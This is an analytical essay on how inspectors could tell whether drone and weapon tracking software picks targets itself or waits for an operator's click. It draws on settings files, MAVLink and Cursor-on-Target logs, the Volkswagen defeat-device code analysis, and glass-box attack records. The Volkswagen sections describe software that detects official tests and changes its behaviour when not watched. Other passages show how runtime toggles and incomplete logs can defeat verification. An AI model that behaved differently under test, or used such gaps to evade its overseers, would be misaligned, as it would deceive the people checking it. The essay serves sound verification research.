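The detector weights show what kinds of object the program can recognise. A detector that distinguishes ten models of lorry suggests what its maker expected to see, but the ten labels might be meant for an operator reading the screen as easily as for an automatic rule. The lack of a detector is more informative, since a program without one can't apply a rule such as "take the top candidate". It could still use a cruder rule, as the Axis camera does when it follows the area with the most movement. The detector may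 also be running on another computer.

Confidence thresholds are common in click-based programs. In DagsHub's *interactive tracker*, a hosted copy of the Ultralytics example in which a user clicks on an object, the threshold is 0.3 and the detector may return at most 20 objects per image. A high threshold might be a slight clue that the designer expected no operator, since nobody would be there to ignore a false detection such as a box around a reflection in a shop window. But a designer might also set it high to keep a busy screen readable.

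A class filter is just as ambiguous, because it is useful whether the software or an operator selects the target. Frigate's *Camera Autotracking*, the manual for an open-source program that runs security cameras, describes a fully automatic function that follows only people unless the user lists other types of object. A filter that removes everything except cars would also help an operator who selects cars by clicking on them.

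The threshold for starting a new track is usually stored in a file with the tracker's other settings. Ultralytics lists twelve settings that its trackers commonly share, including how long to keep a lost track and whether to correct for camera movement. None concerns whether an operator or the software picks the object. A developer could use the same file in a click-based program and an automatic one.

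Before treating a rule that selects the highest-ranked object as more suspicious, an inspector has to check how it ranks the objects. *Single object tracking*, a discussion on the chip maker Hailo's forum, includes code that scores each person in the image and selects the one with the highest score. The score depends on whether the user has clicked on that person's box. An inspector who searched this code for a rule that selects the highest-scoring object would find one, although the user makes the choice by clicking.

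### The flag and the unattended path

An auto-lock flag has little purpose in a program that always waits for a click, so finding one is good evidence that the software can select by itself. Frigate has a civilian equivalent, a setting called "enabled" that is off by default. When it is on, the camera follows an object of a listed type that enters a chosen zone, without a click.

Code that selects an object without an operator is stronger evidence of automatic selection than a flag, because that code performs the selection. A flag may be left over from an older version and control nothing. The code can also exist without a flag, if the program always selects automatically or if some other condition starts the process.

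The inspector has to define the path carefully, however, because opening a track on every car in view is not selection. A click-based program may also pick an object without a person when it re-acquires a lost one. Frigate, for example, searches the area where it lost an object for a set time, and if it finds another object of the same type there, it follows that one. The path that shows a capability for autonomous selection is one that can single out an object before any operator has chosen one. (Re-acquisition code matters too, but it shows that the software can change the target after a click, which is a different finding.)

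Once the inspector has found such a path, a simple test can confirm that it works. The inspector turns the flag on, plays a traffic video to the program without touching the mouse, and watches whether the program picks out a car. If it does, that version of the software has the capability, and the inspector doesn't need to estimate probabilities.

Even a working path doesn't show which mode was in use on a particular day. Frigate users can switch autotracking on and off by network message while the program is running, and the manual suggests enabling it only at night or when nobody is home. In a house where it runs only at night, an inspector would find the flag off at noon and on at midnight, and neither reading would establish how the camera had started a track the previous evening. On some Axis cameras, according to Axis' *Autopilot API*, one network request can turn several automatic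 tracking scenarios on or off and change their priorities.

A setting occasionally holds a trace of past use. Frigate's configuration has an initially empty entry for values that describe how fast the camera's motors move. The program fills it in when a user calibrates the camera for autotracking, then keeps refining the values as it tracks. A filled-in entry therefore suggests that somebody at least prepared the camera for automatic tracking, even if the autotracking flag is now off. It doesn't show when the camera tracked automatically or what it followed.

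Failing to find a flag or code path proves much less than finding one. The inspector may have missed it or examined only one of several computers that work together. Settings can change at run time, and the owner can replace the software after the inspection. Software updates are routine, so a new version the following month would not by itself suggest bad faith.

### Weighing a finding

The likelihood ratio is a standard way to express how much a finding should count. It measures how much more probable the finding is under one explanation than under another:

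LR = P(finding | A) / P(finding | D)

A means the software can select an object by itself, and D means it always needs an operator to designate one. The odds of A against D after a finding are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours D.

The probabilities in the next table are invented. They assume that many programs of both kinds have a class filter, and that only 2% of designation-only programs contain an auto-lock flag, as an unused leftover. They also assume that 40% of programs that can select automatically have no flag, because the automatic mode is always on or starts in some other way. The last column shows the new probability of A for an inspector who initially thought A and D equally likely.

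| Finding | Probability under A | Probability under D | Likelihood ratio | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class filter | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| No class filter | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Auto-lock flag | 60% | 2% | 30 | 97% |
| No auto-lock flag | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 29% |

Whether the inspector finds a class filter hardly changes the estimate. Finding the flag changes it a great deal, while not finding it changes it only moderately. This difference would remain under most reasonable changes to the numbers, but the ratio of 30 would not. If 10% of designation-only programs contained a leftover flag, the ratio would fall to 6 and the new probability to 86%. Better estimates would require a sample of programs whose modes were already known, and there doesn't seem to be one for weapons.

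Weak findings from a tracker's settings usually overlap. The confidence threshold, the class filter and the threshold for new tracks tend to come together in the same tracking package, so an inspector should count them as roughly one finding. Four settings with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 2.1 only if they were independent. The flag and the unattended path also overlap, since the flag is usually there to switch on the path.

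The likelihood ratio changes when the question is which mode started a particular track. If a weapon is known to have both modes, the flag is in its code whether the operator clicked or the software selected the target. The flag's presence therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and does not help an inspector tell which mode was used.

The flag's current value might be more useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspector later finds the flag on after 95% of automatic starts and after 40% of clicks, because crews often leave it on. The flag is then about 2.4 times as likely to be on after an automatic start as after a click. If one track in ten normally starts automatically, finding the flag on raises the probability of an automatic start from 10% to only 21%, so an operator probably still started the track.

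### How outsiders found a hidden switch in diesel cars

Researchers have found a hidden mode switch by reading software without the maker's help. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that reduced emission controls in normal driving. The cars had passed the official tests, but some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

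Emissions tests take place on rollers in a laboratory, where the car follows a published speed profile. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out how the engine computer recognised a test. Bosch, which supplied the computer, documented the result as a variable called the "acoustic condition", which was 1 during a suspected test and 0 on the road. When the engine started, the software checked several temperatures and the air pressure. It then compared the distance driven over time with a set of stored profiles. Once the car had deviated from all of them, the software ruled out a test and changed the engine's settings.

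The researchers obtained technical descriptions of the engine software from websites for people who modify their cars, and copies of the software itself from those sites and from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops. They could not be certain that the descriptions were authentic, so they checked key parts against the code.

They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for the device automatically. It used static analysis, which means that it examined the code without running it. The search had four steps:

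1. Find every place where the code looks up a value on a stored curve.
2. Keep pairs of lookups that use the same elapsed time but different curves.
3. Check that the code compares the distance driven with both results, as a lower and an upper limit.
4. Compare the two curves with the published test cycles.

CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of 963 copies of the software, in less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them (44%). Of those 406, 333 contained at least one active profile. The other 73 also had the code for recognising a test by its driving profile, but their settings disabled it by making every stored curve impossible for a journey to match.

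This is the same distinction as between an unattended path and an auto-lock flag, and it had a similar cause. Contag and colleagues concluded that Bosch wrote the code and that carmakers adapted it to each model by setting constants. A weapon maker that buys tracking software might likewise receive an automatic mode it never asked for. Finding the code would show that the weapon contained the function, but not that its maker wanted it.

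To find out whether the device made a difference, the researchers had to follow the variable further into the code. In at least 268 of the 406 copies, the variable could affect the system that recirculates exhaust gas to reduce nitrogen oxides. The researchers found from the settings that it did change that system's parameters in 247 of these.

CurveDiff could recognise only one design. Contag and colleagues also examined the Fiat 500X by hand and found no trace of Volkswagen's device, but they did find a timer. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the software cleaned one of the emission filters less often. Standard tests last about that long or less. An inspector who searched the Fiat only for Volkswagen's method would have wrongly cleared it.

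### What the car researchers had

Outsiders could do this largely because ordinary drivers owned the cars. The researchers collected hundreds of versions of the software, spanning eight years, without asking the maker's permission. The cars also shared one supplier's engine computer, so a tool built for one model worked on many others. Weapons inspectors would have far fewer copies and no repair portal to download the software from. They might regain some of this advantage if several manufacturers used the same open-source detector and tracker.

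The public test conditions also helped. The device had to contain a description of the official driving cycles, so the researchers could overlay the stored curves on the published ones. They noted that such a match is hard to deny. An automatic selection mode contains no similar data to compare, because it doesn't need to recognise anything as specific as a test. But its maker may have no reason to hide it, and may even advertise it.

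The biggest difference between cars and tracking software is what outsiders can measure. A car's exhaust changes with the mode, so road measurements raised suspicion before anybody had read the code. The Fiat findings also agreed with tests by the German vehicle authority. *Catching defeat devices* (2019), from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, proposes a seven-step method based entirely on vehicle tests, because outsiders find the code hard to evaluate. Outsiders cannot make an equivalent measurement of tracking software after the event, because identical seeds lead to identical tracks, whether an operator or the software chose them. An inspector would need to control the software and run it without an operator.

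### Settings in court

People with complete access to the settings may still disagree about what they are for. About 1.6 million people have sued in England over diesel cars from many manufacturers. Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings* reports that, before the first trial on liability, a judge allowed the public to read the parts of the claims that gave the carmakers' actual parameters and values. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

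According to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the court rejected most of the main allegations. It held that a defeat device must sense that a test is taking place, and that somebody must have intended the emission controls to work differently as a result. Showing that a setting made the controls less effective outside the test was not enough. Even if the court's reading of the law were wrong, the claimants would have to prove that the controls had become less effective, and "desktop analysis will usually be insufficient" without test data. The court also found the test data difficult to interpret.

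The claimants' lawyers say that the judgment interprets the law much more narrowly than courts elsewhere in Europe do. In October 2026 the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

Under the American directive, which considers what the makers intended, a flag that is off by default could support either side. The maker could cite it as proof that the weapon needs an operator, and a critic could ask why the maker had included the function at all. An inspector applying paragraph 25 of the UN text would avoid this argument, because that paragraph does not depend on design purpose.

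The English case also shows how quickly software evidence goes out of date. One of the few devices the court found unlawful was in some Mercedes cars, and an update in December 2015 removed it. Anyone who read the software of an updated car would not have found it. Volkswagen instead added a check to its software. Contag and colleagues found that versions from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, which barely moves in a laboratory test. Californian regulators had already begun investigating the company's cars by then.

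### Making a claim of designation-only easier to check

These limits apply to an inspector looking for something the owner may not want found. A government that wanted to show that its weapon always needs an operator could make the inspector's work much easier, starting with the design. The makers could leave the automatic mode out of the program instead of switching it off with a flag, which can be reversed by changing one value. Adding the mode back would then require someone to write and install new software, which takes longer and is easier to detect.

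The inspector could then list every place in the code that can supply a seed or store the selected track's ID. In the short Ultralytics example, that means following a single variable. The inspector would check that each place runs only after an operator has chosen an object. A program that stops when it loses the car and waits for another click would be simpler to check than one that re-acquires the car by itself, because it would have no exceptions to this rule.

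Finding nothing in such a search would be much stronger evidence that a program has no unattended path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full search would miss the path in 5% of the programs that have one, and would find none in 99% of designation-only programs. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then about 0.05, so an inspector who initially put the probability of an unattended path at 50% would lower it to about 5%. Failing to find an auto-lock flag in the settings lowered it only to 29%.

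The inspector would also need to know that the source code they examined produced the program in the weapon. A build turns source code, which people write and read, into the program a device runs. It is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets an identical file. With a reproducible build, an inspector could build the program from the source, copy the program from a weapon chosen at random and compare the two. Publishing the source would let outside experts repeat both the search and the build.

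Arms control specialists face a similar problem with the instruments that inspectors use to check nuclear warheads. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, say that inspectors should have the source code, the finished program and the compiler that turns one into the other. They call checks on these "necessary but not sufficient", because a match between files may not reveal changes to the hardware, outside software libraries or the settings around the program.

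Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to inspection than technical difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers having inspectors review code to check that nobody is training very large AI models. It rates this as moderately feasible within one to two years and not especially difficult technically, but warns that the access required could create privacy and security risks. A tracking program is far smaller than the software used to train such models, so it should be quicker to read.

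The tracking software is also too small for other checks to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concentrates on large-scale AI and notes that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses. Inspectors could not rely on monitoring big data centres to find such models. A state might offer to show only the code that handles selection, but the inspector would then have to trust that nothing in the hidden code could also seed the tracker.

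Repeated testing could help detect software changes made after an inspection. Vavrek and colleagues ran a radiation detector 100 times with randomly chosen settings and recorded the results as a baseline. They later repeated the same sequence. All the results stayed within the expected range when the system was unaltered, but 38 of the 100 raised an alarm after the researchers altered it.

An inspector could check a tracking program for changes by playing it the same set of traffic videos, with and without clicks, on each visit. If the program is deterministic, every box should match the earlier run, so even a small difference would show that something had changed. The method can reveal only changes that affect how the program handles the situations in those videos. It would also flag legitimate improvements to the detector, so the state would have to declare each update and let the inspector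 read the new version.

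## Evidence from logs and recovered weapons

An inspector can read a weapon's software to learn what that version can do, but needs a record made while the weapon was running to learn how a particular track started. Drones, cameras and command systems already exchange such records in published formats, whose definitions list what a message can contain.

### Commands that start a track

MAVLink is an open format for the messages that small drones, their cameras and their ground stations send each other. Two of its commands start a visual track. One specifies a point in the image and a radius around it, and the other specifies two corners of a rectangle. Both include a number for the camera and give positions as fractions of the image, with 0 at the left or top edge and 1 at the right or bottom edge.

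Suppose the control-room camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. If the operator clicks on the white car at (460, 262), the tracking command contains the point (0.359, 0.364). If the detector's box around the car is used instead, the command contains a rectangle from (0.322, 0.319) to (0.397, 0.403). Neither command has a field for who or what chose the coordinates.

The camera sends status messages while it tracks. One gives the current point or rectangle, and another gives the object's latitude, longitude, speed and distance. Neither has a field for the origin of the track. The format does have a field for which component has primary control of the gimbal, the motorised mount that turns the camera, but this field identifies equipment, such as a ground station, and not a person.

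Either an operator or software can send the tracking commands. *GimbalManagerCameraTrack*, a definition from the Robot Operating System (ROS, a widely used toolkit for robot software), lets other programs request them. According to ArduPilot's *Control a Camera*, the open-source autopilot has supported the commands since version 4.5.0. Each message's header identifies the component that sent it, so a log could show that a track command came from the drone's own computer. This would be good evidence against a live click, unless that computer was passing on an operator's command. A command from the ground station is weaker evidence of a click, because a program there may have chosen the object.

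A track command could also fall between an operator's click and automatic selection. MAVLink's description of the camera number allows for its use in a mission, a list of instructions stored before the flight. If a mission contained a track command, a person would have chosen the coordinates in the picture in advance, without knowing which object would be there when the command ran.

The traces a snapped click leaves depend on which device does the snapping. In the earlier example, the operator clicks on the half-hidden car at (350, 262) and gets the white car. If the camera does the snapping, the command contains the point (0.273, 0.364), but the first status message gives a box whose left edge is at 0.322. The point is outside the box, so the log is evidence that somebody or something pointed at one place and the software tracked an object at another. If the ground station does the snapping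 and sends a rectangle, the log contains only the white car's box, which is exactly what an automatic rule would have sent.

The position of a point within the box can also help show whether software calculated it. Software that turns a box into a point would most naturally use the centre, which for the white car is (460, 260). Clicks spread evenly over the central ellipse that Wang and colleagues used for their simulated points, about 1,130 pixels, would hit the exact centre pixel about once in 1,100 tries. People aim for the middle, so the true rate would be higher. Even so, if all twenty points in a log were exact centres, software almost certainly calculated them. An operator might still have picked each car, with the ground station moving every click to the middle of the nearest box.

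### Missing messages and misleading names

A log with no track command does not prove that nobody sent one. MAVLink can stream a drone's log over the radio link in two kinds of message, and only one requires the receiver to confirm that it arrived. Both have sequence numbers, so an examiner can see where messages are missing. If the log covers commands and the sequence has no gaps, the absence of a track command is much stronger evidence that nobody sent one.

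Times in the log can also be misread. The format's flight information message has a take-off time field whose name ends in "utc", the abbreviation for the world's standard time. According to the format's notes, the name is wrong and the field holds the time since the system started up. An investigator who took the name literally could match the log to the wrong part of a video, and so to the wrong car.

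### Human-entered and machine-generated positions

Cursor on Target is a message format that military systems use to share what an object is, where it is and when it was there. *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target* (Butler, 2005) dates the idea to June 2002. Butler worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. The basic message has only 12 required fields.

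The "how" field in a Cursor-on-Target (CoT) message describes the coordinates, not the choice of object, though it looks like the field an investigator wants. *CoT messages*, a guide for developers, lists three common values: "h-e" for human-entered, "m-g" for a machine-generated GPS position, and "h-g-i-g-o" for a position that a human generated by observation with GPS. Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues (2009), in *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide*, call the field a "hint about how the coordinates were generated". According to *CoT Domain Model*, it is meant to suggest what errors to expect, so that systems combining several reports can decide how to weight each one.

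The value can therefore be correct and still mislead a reader about who selected the target. If an operator clicks on the white car and the software calculates its position, the position might be marked as machine-generated, although a person chose the car. If a detector picks the white car and an operator types its position into another system, the message might be marked "h-e", although the software made the choice.

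The "how" field may also be missing. Kristan and colleagues list it as required, but the sample message in their guide, which they present as compliant, leaves it out.

Butler deliberately left out a field for "whom". He argued that people who asked for it almost always wanted to infer something else, such as whether a unit carried a particular piece of equipment, and that it would be better to report that directly. He also left out a confidence score, because each part of an identification has its own. For example, he was certain that the red oak outside his office was a plant, 90% sure it was an oak and 70% sure it was a red oak. Both omissions make sense for sharing positions, but they leave an investigator without the person's identity or the detector's score.

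Messages that request an action, which Butler calls taskings, come closer to showing who determined the target. They can also name who is to do the task and who authorized it. An authorization for a particular vehicle, sent before the track began, would be good evidence that a person determined the target. If the tasking covered an area or a type of vehicle, the authorization would show only that someone had approved a search.

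An investigator also needs to know which copy of a message they have. *CoT Domain Model* says that the latest message about an object overwrites earlier ones, so a position that an operator corrected by hand could replace the automatic report that first drew attention to the car. The same guide allows systems to save bandwidth by sending a reference to the details instead of the details themselves. The router that Kristan and colleagues describe can alter messages before passing them on, but it keeps a copy from before the change, which would be the better evidence.

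Another optional part of the message lists the systems that have handled it, with a time for each. If the list shows that an operator's console handled the message before the track began, a person had an opportunity to see it. If no console is listed, the operator may never have seen the message, or the console may not add its name to the list.

### Records inside the video

Military surveillance video often contains embedded data. The Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB), an American body, publishes the formats. The software company ImpleoTV's list of fields for one format, ST 0601, includes the target's latitude, longitude and elevation, and the width and height of the "track gate", the window around the tracked object. These fields show where the tracker was pointed and how large an area it covered.

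ST 0903, titled "Video Moving Target Indicator and Track Metadata" according to the documentation of the open-source library jMISB, records more about tracking. For each tracker, ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists a track ID, a detection status, start and end times, and the algorithm. The algorithm would usually be the same after a click as after an automatic start. The start time may show when the tracker opened the track rather than when someone selected the target.

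ST 0903 may be most useful for its information about the objects that nobody selected. Haivision's *Monitoring VMTI Metadata*, a video product manual, describes a display that lists each target's ID, label and confidence. An investigator with that list for the first frame of a track could check whether the tracked car was the top candidate, and could repeat the check over many tracks. Haivision warns that the values appear only if the software that produced the data supplied them.

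The list of targets in a file may also be incomplete. ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies* describes a checking tool that accepts a file as long as the number of targets reported is not larger than the total number detected. A file could therefore report five cars out of forty and pass. The tracked car might have the highest score of those five even if the detector scored an unreported car higher. The tool's other checks also test whether the fields are consistent with each other, not whether they are true.

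NATO's standard for exchanging tracks is STANAG 4676. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates the latest edition of the standard's technical document to March 2022. The contents list of the NATO (2014) edition includes a section on a "Lineage Class". In data management, lineage normally means a record of where data came from and what was done to them. Such a record might identify the sensor and the program behind a track, but it would have to include operator clicks to show whether an operator or the software selected the object.

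The table shows what each kind of record would contain if the software filled it in as intended.

| Record | Free click | Snapped click | Automatic seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point command in MAVLink | The clicked point | The clicked point, if the camera does the snapping | A calculated point |
| Rectangle command in MAVLink | A box built around the click | The detector's box | The detector's box |
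| "How" in Cursor on Target | Source of the position | Source of the position | Source of the position |
| Tracker fields in ST 0903 | ID, status, times, algorithm | ID, status, times, algorithm | ID, status, times, algorithm |

Manufacturers could add a log field for the source of the seed, with values such as "operator" and "software". Its usefulness as evidence would depend on the code that fills it in. If a ground station marks every seed that passes through it as "operator", the entry will be the same after a click and after an automatic start, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Tamper protection would show that nobody had changed the entry later, but not that it was correct when written. An investigator with the log would still need the version of the software that wrote it.

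### Did the track start before the radio link failed?

Even without a field recording how the target was selected, a log can sometimes show whether an operator or the software chose it. Suppose a recovered drone's memory shows that its radio link failed 310 seconds after start-up. If the program selected a white car at 295 seconds, either an operator or the software could have chosen it. If the selection came at 340 seconds, nobody on the ground could have clicked on the car at that moment.

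That would be strong evidence of autonomous selection, but the investigator would have to rule out two other explanations. The program might have been re-acquiring a car the operator had clicked on earlier, or carrying out a command stored before the flight.

This test is useful because many arguments about autonomy in real weapons start from the claim that a drone had no link to its operator. Losing the link at the end of the flight does not show whether a person had already chosen the target.

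### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute about what the Kargu-2 did in Libya began in March 2021 with a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored sanctions for the Security Council. The panel wrote that in 2020, as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

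The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it needed to establish which weapons had reached Libya and who had supplied them. Identifying a drone as a Kargu-2 was enough for that. The report did not publish a flight log, software from a recovered drone or video showing how one had selected its target. It also did not link the autonomous function to a particular strike, and its use of "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone hit any given convoy.

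The statement about programming is compatible with at least three sequences of events:

- An operator clicked on a vehicle, the link failed and the tracker kept following that vehicle.
- Somebody entered a location before launch, and the drone went there without looking for a particular object.
- Somebody entered a type of target, and the software chose an object of that type after launch.

Only the last is autonomous selection. The word "find" suggests it, and the panel may have had information that it did not publish. But "find" could also describe the drone's capabilities, perhaps as its maker advertised them, rather than what it did in Libya.

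Statements by the drone's maker, STM, are mixed evidence. The company advertised image processing and machine-learning software on board the drone, which suggests that it carried a detector. In 2021 its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the newspaper Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so after the UN report, and the statement concerns the drone's design, not its use in Libya.

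The report therefore supports the claim that Kargu-2 drones were in Libya, and gives some reason to think that they could attack without a link. We don't know whether any of them selected its own target. Investigators would probably have learned more from one recovered drone's log, showing when the target was selected and when the link failed, than from all the later argument about the report's wording.

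### Cases from Ukraine

Drones that keep following a target chosen by an operator have become common in Ukraine because of jamming. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German software company, announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a contract with the US Department of Defense. According to the company, an operator picks a target on the screen and the software keeps following it if the signal fails. This is operator designation followed by automatic tracking, provided the software does not switch to another vehicle on the way.

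That account relies mainly on the maker's statements. Video can add evidence when it shows an operator's cursor settling on a vehicle before the tracking box appears. The box alone adds little, since the same box appears when the software starts the tracker automatically. A recording made at the operator's end also stops when the link fails, so it misses the part of the flight in which the software might have switched to another vehicle.

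After Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, officials said the drones had used a mixture of remote control and automation. The Security Service of Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route to their assigned targets. If this is accurate, people chose the targets in advance, but no operator was in contact with those drones at the end. The service also published video of aircraft under attack, which confirms the attack but does not show which drones were under remote control.

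The clearest claims of autonomous selection concern Russian drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published a description of the V2U, a drone that Russian forces were using in the Sumy region. HUR said the drone's main feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself. The agency also listed the drone's parts, including a commercial computer module that can run AI software.

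The V2U's computer module, which other people could check, shows that the drone had enough processing power for a detector. A drone that sends labelled boxes to an operator would need a similar module, so the module alone does not show that the V2U selects its own targets. HUR made that claim without publishing code, a log or a test to support it.

Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, made a similar claim in the same month about a new version of the Shahed, the long-range drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds. He wrote that it could see, analyse and decide without commands from outside. He too drew on parts found in the drone, including a thermal camera and an AI computer. Those parts don't show whether the software was programmed to find any vehicle of a certain type or to recognise one place that a person had chosen before launch.

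| Case | Hardware | Software or log | Video | Maker | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya | Type identified | None published | None showing selection | Operator must press the button | UN panel: attacks without a data link |
| Auterion kits, Ukraine | Commercial product | None published for a particular strike | Can show an operator's choice | Operator picks, software follows | US contract for supply |
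| Attack on Russian bases, June 2025 | Little public | None published | Shows the attack | Not a separate source | Assigned targets, some drones without signal |
| V2U | Parts listed by HUR | None published | Not part of HUR's case for selection | Not a source for the claim | HUR: selects its own targets |
| New Shahed version | Parts described | None published | Not part of the claim | Not a source for the claim | Ukrainian general: decides without commands |

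Ukrainian officials have much better access to Russian wreckage than others outside Russia, and they need to understand these drones to defend against them. They also have reasons to make Russian weapons look alarming. Their claims deserve more weight than rumour, particularly where they list parts that others can examine. However, the published evidence on the V2U and the Shahed is stronger on what software the drones could run than on what they did.

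Intact storage from either drone could supply much of the missing evidence. Detector weights would show which types of object the software recognised, and a mission file might show whether somebody had entered a location, an image of one object or a list of object types. Both would show how the drone was set up, but not necessarily what happened in its last minute.

### Harpy and SPICE-250

Some makers advertise that their weapons select their own targets, so investigators can learn this without recovering wreckage. One of two such weapons Sari describes in his article for the Lieber Institute is the Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries that attacks radars. Forces can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems and attacks a radar whose signal matches. If the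 radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

When forces launch a Harpy in this way, the weapon always chooses the particular radar, so investigators don't need a log to establish that the selection was automatic. They would still need one to find out which radar it chose and why.

Like the systems in the earlier sections, the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, uses images. According to Sari's article, its automatic target recognition mode learns before a strike what types of target look like, then compares them with its camera images. The software uses visible features as substitutes for the facts that make something a lawful target. The user sets a policy that determines whether the bomb may attack a secondary target.

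The documents show that the bomb has a mode in which software matches objects to a type. They do not show whether a crew used this mode on a given strike, or what policy the crew had set for secondary targets. The mission settings and a log would therefore be as important as they would be for a weapon whose maker had never mentioned automatic selection.

How much the stored settings reveal depends on the weapon's design. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) note that some weapons require users to enter specific rules and limits for every mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. A mission stored on the first kind of weapon would show what the users had specified for that attack, such as an area, time limit and target type. A stored mode number would show only which option they had picked, and an investigator would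 need the maker's documents to learn what that option allowed.

Kayser and Pletsch point out that early automatic weapons, such as the guns that defend ships and bases, stay in one place with their users nearby. This also makes them easier to investigate, because the crew can tell an investigator which mode was on and other people may have seen the same events. When a drone loses contact with its operator many kilometres away, there are no such witnesses to its last minutes, so investigators rely far more on its records.

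## Proposals for checking human designation

Records of how a weapon chose its target are often missing, so some researchers want armed forces to create them for every attack, in a form that outsiders can check. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann published an early version of this idea for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group Sharkey belonged to. They assumed a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated and semi-autonomous ones.

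*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that a semi-autonomous weapon may already find, track and rank targets by itself and wait only for a "go" signal. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch, much like setting an auto-lock flag. Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and think armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive anyway. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that even if inspectors read the program and found no such option, its owner could load a modified version soon afterwards.

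The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, came to a similar view. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* calls arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission opposed a global ban but urged the government to develop ways of showing other countries that such a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details.

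Inspectors may be able to check for human designation in software that its makers have designed for inspection. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes dividing a weapon's software into closed zones, which inspectors never see, and open zones, which they can read. A checkpoint between the two would accept instructions only from approved sources, such as a console operated by a person. Inspectors would assume that the closed zones contain AI and would read only the open zones and the checkpoint, which could be short. In a tracking program, the checkpoint would sit where the tracker receives the seed.

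Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of many current systems may be too interconnected to separate in this way, and that any inspection gives certainty only in the very short term. Gubrud and Altmann avoid the second problem by checking each attack afterward.

They also argue that a militarily useful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its automatic mode, which a state would struggle to hide. This argument is more convincing for a large aircraft than for a small drone. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that fire by themselves.

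### Sealing a record of each attack

The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can recover the text from the code.

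Gubrud and Altmann's scheme has six steps:

1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The armed forces keep the part of this recording that covers the selection of the target and the command to engage it.
3. A "glass box" at the console stores the hash of that record with the time of the command. Unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open for anyone to examine. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
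4. A second glass box, on the weapon, stores the time at which the weapon acted and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its identifier to this box.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the contents of both boxes and check that the boxes work.
6. The organisation later asks for the original record of some attacks, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one.

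Altmann expects the organisation to wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, so that the record no longer helps an enemy. It could choose attacks to check at random or in response to suspicions, for example that a weapon reacted faster than a person could or that a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control.

Comparing the two times can show that the weapon acted before the console sent the command, which means the command did not cause the attack. This comparison is reliable only if the two clocks differ by less than the time between the two events. For example, if the weapon's clock is half a second ahead of the console's, a weapon that acted 0.3 seconds before the command would appear to have acted 0.2 seconds after it.

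A weapon that destroys itself when it strikes also destroys its glass box. In Altmann's 2024 version, such a weapon sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station calculates and stores both hashes. This saves the record, but both halves of the evidence now come from the station. The station also has no data on what the weapon did after its last message. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need to be worked out.

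### What the record of a click would need

The original scheme records the time of the command to engage, not the time the tracker received its seed. An attack would therefore pass the comparison of times even if the software picked the target and the operator then pressed "go". Gubrud and Altmann criticise the American directive for leaving it unclear whether "selection" requires the operator to put a cursor on the target, or whether just saying "Go" is enough when only one is in view. They suggest that a treaty could require an unmistakable action to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the engagement.

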